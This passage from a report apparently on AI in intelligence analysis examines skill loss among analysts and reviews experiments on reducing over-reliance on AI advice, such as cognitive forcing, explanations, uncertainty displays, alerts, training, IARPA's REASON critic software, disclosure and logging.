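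Pfaff, who teaches at the National Intelligence University, also expects AI to pull analysts towards mainstream interpretations, although US standards require them to consider alternatives. She is less convincing when she suggests that language models cannot generate new knowledge, since they have now proved theorems that nobody had proved before. But the argument about framing doesn't depend on that claim, and a more capable model might have more influence on how analysts frame a question.

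In *AI and Expertise*, an essay published by the CIA, Martin (a pen name) describes intelligence as a form of delegation, in which decision-makers hand over their "senses and sense-making" because they cannot attend a foreign government's meetings or inspect its missiles. On this view, an analyst who leaves the interpretation to AI is delegating a task that was already delegated to them. The decision-maker may not know that the analyst has done this.

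In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson argues that digital platforms that reward speed and easy-to-read products gradually make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain. An analyst who waits a day for another report may look less productive than one who publishes at once. He adds that these pressures rarely cause immediate errors. If he is right, a steady error rate would not be good evidence that an agency has avoided the problem.

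*Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025), from the US research organisation RAND, recommended that the Department of the Air Force prepare for the "potential atrophy" of analysts' skills, for example by building datasets for training them. These datasets could also be used to test whether analysts' skills were declining. Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI affects its users.

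### Which skills can safely lapse?

Few analysts today could do long calculations by hand as quickly as their predecessors, but hardly anyone would call this a loss to intelligence work. Similarly, if AI translates and counts reliably, the time it saves may be worth more than the skills analysts lose.

This argument is strongest when the tool is always available and people can catch its mistakes without the skill they have lost. Counting aircraft nearly meets these conditions, because a second person or another program can recount them. The argument is much weaker for judging whether a source is lying, because the analyst would need that same skill to notice the AI's mistake. The tool may also be unavailable when secure networks fail, which is most likely in a crisis.

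AI may also strengthen skills. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better on measures of colonoscopy quality. The study looked back at only six doctors, so differences between individuals could explain the result. AI can also widen the search for explanations, as the strongest models did in Zhong's comparison with published reports. It is unknown whether a group of analysts using AI would consider more explanations overall or all consider the same longer list.

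*After the Intelligence Cycle*, a practitioner's opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that finished reports leave out much of an analyst's best work, such as the alternatives considered and the doubts about sources. With AI, analysts would have time to carry out and record every step, and the record would be valuable to a reviewer or a new colleague. But if the AI carried out the steps, the record would not show that the analyst had thought them through.

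### Why junior analysts are the hardest case

Experienced analysts who use AI risk losing skills, and new analysts may never acquire them. Ke and colleagues call the failure to acquire skills "never-skilling" in a 2026 paper on medical training that Liu and colleagues cite.

Beginners learn by doing the work that an agency can most easily give to AI. The defence analysts in Hepenstal's study had learned to spot the unusual by reading routine reports. A junior analyst who reads only summaries may never develop that ability. Pfaff adds that beginners who work with AI may have fewer of the exchanges with mentors that teach them to think analytically.

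Yet beginners often gain the most from AI in the short term, so managers have good reason to give it to them first. In Norway, only the inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, and Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving trainees priority. But beginners can be the least able to notice AI's mistakes. In Dratsch's mammogram study, wrong AI suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists far more often than very experienced ones.

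A junior analyst may wait years to find out whether a judgement was right, whereas a trainee doctor can learn from the laboratory whether a growth was an adenoma. Supervisors can also tell little about what a junior analyst understands from a draft that AI has improved.

To find out whether AI keeps new analysts from learning skills, an agency would have to train some with AI and others without it, then give both groups old cases with known outcomes to analyse unaided. A before-and-after test would not work, because it measures only the loss of skills that analysts already had. If the agency gives every recruit AI from the first day, it will have no comparison group. It can't use results from today's senior analysts instead, because they learned the work before these tools existed.

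## What reduces over-reliance?

Several remedies make people accept fewer of an AI system's wrong answers, but most also seem to make people reject more of its right answers. Researchers have tested hardly any of these remedies on intelligence analysts.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the system is right when it disagrees with the analyst. In the earlier example of 100 questions, an analyst accepted 95% of the AI's right advice on 22 disputed questions and 50% of its wrong advice on the other 12. Suppose a new display cuts those figures to 80% and 30%. On average, the analyst avoids 2.4 errors but makes 3.3 new ones, so the total score falls. An agency might still want the display if accepting wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice, but it needs to measure both to decide.

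### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that users have to think before they accept its advice. Medicine and aviation used the idea first, in checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI system made suggestions and explained them, but it misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. With cognitive forcing, people had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first. In other conditions, people saw the suggestion immediately or had no AI. These are the results for picking the ingredient:

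| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing prevented a quarter of the cases in which people followed a wrong suggestion, but people with forcing still did much worse on meals where the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. Forcing also left overall accuracy almost unchanged, because it made people less accurate when the AI was right. The averages imply that people with forcing were right on about 67% of those meals, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. None of the three versions of forcing was clearly better than the others.

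The dislike of forcing that designers worry about was slight in this experiment. On five-point scales, people trusted the forcing designs a little less and were a little less keen to use them, though both differences could be due to chance. They did find them more complex, with an average rating of 2.95 instead of 2.64. More worryingly, people who liked and trusted a system more did worse when it was wrong. An agency that chose its tools by user satisfaction could end up with the ones whose errors its analysts are most likely to miss.

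### Does forcing work with language models?

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three ways of changing a language model's advice. Their 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated how many beans were in two jars. After each answer, they saw advice from GPT-4o that was as likely to be bad as good, and then answered again. One group saw the ordinary advice, and a second also saw a reminder to verify it. A third saw the advice with the words the model had been least certain about highlighted. A fourth saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it.

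The results for the logic questions cover only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer:

| Form of advice | Accepted wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56% | 34% |
| With a reminder to verify | 44% | 29% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| With the answer left unstated | 37% | 42% |

The first column includes people who swapped one wrong answer for another, so these rates don't measure the same thing as the over-reliance rates given earlier for doctors. Highlighting and unstated answers clearly reduced acceptance of wrong advice. People using these designs also rejected more right advice, although that increase could be due to chance. No version significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers.

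The trade-off was clearer with the jars. When the advice left out the final calculation, the share of people who moved at all towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who ignored good advice rose from 9% to 33%. People also spent much longer on the task.

The reminder to verify was the only change that improved both figures on the logic questions. It would also be the easiest to add, since it is one fixed sentence. But the evidence for it is weak, because the improvement was barely statistically significant, was one of a dozen such comparisons, and did not appear with the jars. Bo and colleagues also caution that people may stop noticing a reminder they see every day.

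An analyst reviewing a long draft has a harder job than someone choosing among five answers. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to the analyst's in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising product reviews. Three of the plans had a fault, such as a missing step, that carried over into the draft. Before giving feedback, some people had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both. A control group did neither.

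The assumptions exercise reduced over-reliance only in comparison with the what-if exercise, although the paper's summary says that it "most effectively reduced overreliance". None of the exercises differed significantly from the control group on over-reliance. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants, the assumptions exercise was associated with less accurate feedback than no exercise. People rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either alone, but the combination did not help them find significantly more faults.

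Forcing has also failed in a professional field. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Forcing worked least well for participants who did not enjoy effortful thinking, presumably the people it is most meant to help.

On this evidence, it is reasonable to ask analysts to record their own judgement before they see the AI's, partly because this lets an agency measure how much they rely on the AI, but it is unlikely to be enough on its own.

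### When do explanations help?

Explanations often make wrong answers more convincing, although they are supposed to help people notice the errors. People may take the presence of reasons as a sign of competence, and checking those reasons can take as long as doing the task.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. In its simplest form, the argument is that a check is worthwhile when:

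chance that the advice is wrong × cost of the error > effort of checking

Suppose an error would give an analyst an extra hour of work. If the system is wrong 20% of the time, a check is worth making if it takes up to 12 minutes, but at an error rate of 2% that limit falls to just over one minute. As systems improve, checks therefore have to become quicker, or sensible people will stop making them.

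The team tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the exit from a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. Highlighting reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, where finding the way unaided took the most effort, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Routes written out as directions ("left, up, right, up") did not help, because people had to trace them square by square. Higher pay for right answers also reduced over-reliance.

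In the largest mazes, people shown highlighting were also more accurate overall, so they were not simply rejecting more answers, right or wrong. Making answers easier to check is therefore one of the few remedies with some evidence that it can avoid the trade-off. However, the researchers built the explanations so that every wrong answer came with a visible fault, whereas a language model can give a coherent argument for a false conclusion.

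In an intelligence report, the nearest equivalent to a highlighted route is a link that opens the source at the exact sentence behind a claim. An analyst could then check in seconds whether a maintenance notice gives March or May as the date of the runway repairs. A link cannot make it that easy to check the judgement that the aircraft are there to intimidate a neighbour.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), examined why explanations can have opposite effects at the same time. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, before and after seeing an AI system's answer. The system was normally 98% accurate, so the researchers tampered with some of the car data to make it fail. About half the participants also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the system's answer.

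The explanations made the system seem more transparent, and seeing it as more transparent was directly linked to fewer switches from a right answer to a wrong one. But people who saw it as more transparent also thought it more competent and gave it more of the responsibility for the result, and both were linked to more of these switches. The researchers found no comparable effects on how often people accepted right advice.

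The experiment randomised only the explanations. A survey after the task measured trust and responsibility, so the answers may partly reflect what people had already done. Still, the result fits the wider pattern, and it suggests that explanations should make errors visible without implying that someone else has already checked for them. Giving people some control may also help, since the professionals in Hood's experiments became more accurate when they could choose how much explanation to see.

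### Showing uncertainty

A display of uncertainty can show people where to be careful only if it measures the kind of uncertainty that matters to them. Bo and colleagues tested highlighting that marked words to which the model had given a low probability. But a model can give a low probability to "roughly" because "about" would fit equally well, and a high probability to a false date, so an analyst who followed the highlighting would check the wrong word.

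Expressing doubt about the whole answer has worked better. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues described earlier, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Such an improvement need not increase under-reliance. However, it depends on good calibration, because if the model's confidence is high when it is wrong, the wording will be confident too.

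An assessment must also still convey its uncertainty when it reaches the minister. The British signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for the government, commissioned research on this from the Alan Turing Institute. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) draws on individual and group interviews with 30 analysts and officials, and on an exercise with 16 senior officials. In the exercise, the officials received intelligence assessments about a fictional threat to an election, based on the invented output of an AI system.

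Officials were generally more confident in AI's ability to identify an event than in its ability to explain the cause. They also trusted AI-derived intelligence more when a non-AI source supported it, which is sensible as long as that source is independent.

Hughes and colleagues recommend standard wording for the limits of AI-derived intelligence. They also recommend keeping the main report readable for people with no technical training, providing details of the system's performance on request, and offering ministers and officials a short expert briefing before high-stakes decisions. The exercise did not compare different ways of presenting uncertainty, so it can't show whether any of these measures would lead ministers to reject more wrong judgements or just to distrust AI in general.

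### Alerts that direct attention

If a system only tells people where to look, they have no recommendation to copy. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes a test of this approach with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles. RealKM (2026) identifies the research as a 2025 paper by Poulidis, Ge, Bastani and Bastani. The players had no help in some games. In others, an AI system showed them the best move at critical moments, or it only alerted them that the moment was critical.

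Players made better decisions when they were shown the best move, or only alerted that a position mattered, than they did without help. Being shown the move helped most at the time, but players then made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed. One admitted to becoming lazy and said they "just trusted" the recommendations. Players who got only an alert thought harder and also played better on later moves. For experts, alerts gave more than 70% of the benefit of being shown the move. Weaker players gained less, because an alert is little use to someone who can't work out what to do.

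The system's advice was highly accurate, so the experiment did not test whether alerts make people less likely to accept wrong advice. Alerts could also cause errors of omission. An alert that munitions have moved would leave the analyst to decide why they moved, but if the system missed the movement, an analyst who relied on alerts might never consider it.

### Training and accountability

In *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, Ellison (2026) argues that analysts need to be able to ask which questions an AI tool suits, whether the data it learned from resemble the data at hand, and what its output represents. An estimate of how likely an attack is, for instance, does not explain what would cause one. Ellison does not think analysts need to learn how to build AI tools, whereas many proposals for training them concentrate on how AI works. Ellison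 makes a reasonable case but does not test a training course.

In the experiments described earlier, doctors in Pakistan and consultants still accepted wrong advice after training, and people with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to automation bias. A brief course could conceivably harm analysts by raising their confidence more than their skill.

Practice with immediate feedback looks more promising. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, feedback combined with payment helped people reject more wrong answers and accept slightly more right ones. This is the best evidence that a remedy can reduce both kinds of error. An agency could imitate it by giving analysts old cases, some with planted AI errors, and showing them the result after each one. The cases would also have to include plenty of sound AI output, or analysts would learn to reject everything. Experienced people would need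 to spend time writing the cases, and nobody knows how long the benefit would last.

Accountability may help for a similar reason. People who expect to defend a judgement have more reason to examine it, and Matschak's results suggest that this motive weakens when they feel the AI shares the responsibility. The old flight experiments suggest that it matters whether people answer for the accuracy of a decision. Putting an analyst's name on a report probably does little if nobody will ask how the analyst checked it. Blaming analysts for following bad advice but not for ignoring good advice would push them towards under-reliance.

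### AI as a critic

All these remedies try to improve how people respond to an AI system's answer. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that even cognitive forcing centres on the machine's recommendation, because the system explains only its own choice. The paper proposes building decision support around hypotheses instead.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, applies a related idea to intelligence reports in its REASON programme. According to IARPA's *REASON*, the analyst writes the draft, and the software comments on its evidence and reasoning much as a grammar checker comments on grammar. HSToday reports that the teams building the software must find ways to locate further evidence for and against the draft's conclusions, and to identify strengths and weaknesses in its argument.

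Suppose an analyst has written that the aircraft came because of runway repairs. The software might point out the email that postponed the work, or that the conclusion depends on a single notice. The analyst would then decide how to respond. This order has the advantage of the forcing design in which people answer first. It also partly addresses Pfaff's concern that AI frames a question before the analyst has thought about it.

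The job is harder than checking grammar and spelling because, as the programme's manager, Steven Rieber, told DefenseScoop, real-life reasoning about complex issues has no comparable formal rules. He said at the time that "such technology does not exist". Today's language models can write such comments, but their criticisms can be plausible but wrong.

IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) said the agency would spend nearly four years on the REASON programme. An independent team would test whether its software helped analysts find valuable evidence, recognise strengths and weaknesses in their reasoning, and write better reports. No results from this test appear to be public.

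Software that finds evidence against an analyst's conclusion helps only if the analyst takes that evidence seriously, and IARPA's own example suggests that this may not happen. Before the Iraq war, almost all the US agencies' information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons laboratories came from an informant codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. A later commission found that people had discounted or ignored contrary evidence. An analyst who has already written a draft may also be reluctant to change it, which would be under-reliance on the software.

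Analysts could over-rely on comments too, by deleting a sound paragraph because of a mistaken comment or by assuming that a paragraph with no comments has passed a check. To measure this, the evaluators would need to give analysts some wrong comments and leave some real weaknesses unmarked, because better reports on average would not show whether analysts could tell good criticism from bad.

### New rules for tradecraft

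Agencies could also change their rules for written analysis. They could require analysts to disclose AI's contribution, consult more than one model, or log how they used the models. Disclosure would inform the reader, a second model's answer may alert the analyst to a problem, and a log would mainly help whoever investigates afterwards.

The most developed proposal is to disclose when a report has used AI. Hughes and colleagues want official guidance on when this is needed, since readers would soon ignore notes about every use of translation software. The British police inspectorate also wants declarations. These would help a reviewer decide what to check, but they might not make readers more sceptical. In the experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, people followed advice more readily when they knew it came from AI. Hughes and colleagues also recommend a formal accreditation scheme for AI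 systems, which raises the same worry. Accreditation could keep poor systems out, but analysts might defer to the label, as the West Point cadets did to a claim of extensive testing.

A second model is more useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two models each get 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, they disagree on 32% of questions, and when they agree they are wrong about 6% of the time. If half of each model's errors are shared, they disagree on only 20%, and when they agree they are wrong 12.5% of the time. Disagreement shows the analyst where to look, like one of the chess alerts, but agreement can be dangerous because two matching answers may look like independent confirmation. Wu and colleagues tested models from different companies, but they measured the accuracy of the combined advice, not how people respond when the models agree.

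A log of prompts and outputs would have shown within minutes where the West Midlands football match came from, though it would not stop an analyst from accepting a wrong answer at the time. British intelligence standards already require analysis to be auditable, so keeping a log would extend an existing duty. If the log also recorded the analyst's first answer, an agency could use it to measure reliance. Logging would require storage and be somewhat intrusive, and it might lead people who don't want colleagues to read their prompts to use chatbots without recording it.

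Researchers have tested forcing, explanations and displays of uncertainty in controlled experiments, though seldom with professional analysts. Nobody seems to have tested the three rules in this way. Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, explains why such tests are difficult. Few military analysts are free to take part, so a study may be too small for a statistically significant result, and people rarely find out what would have happened if they had decided differently. An agency could solve part of the problem by first introducing a rule in half its teams, chosen at random, and then giving every team the same old cases with AI advice that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.
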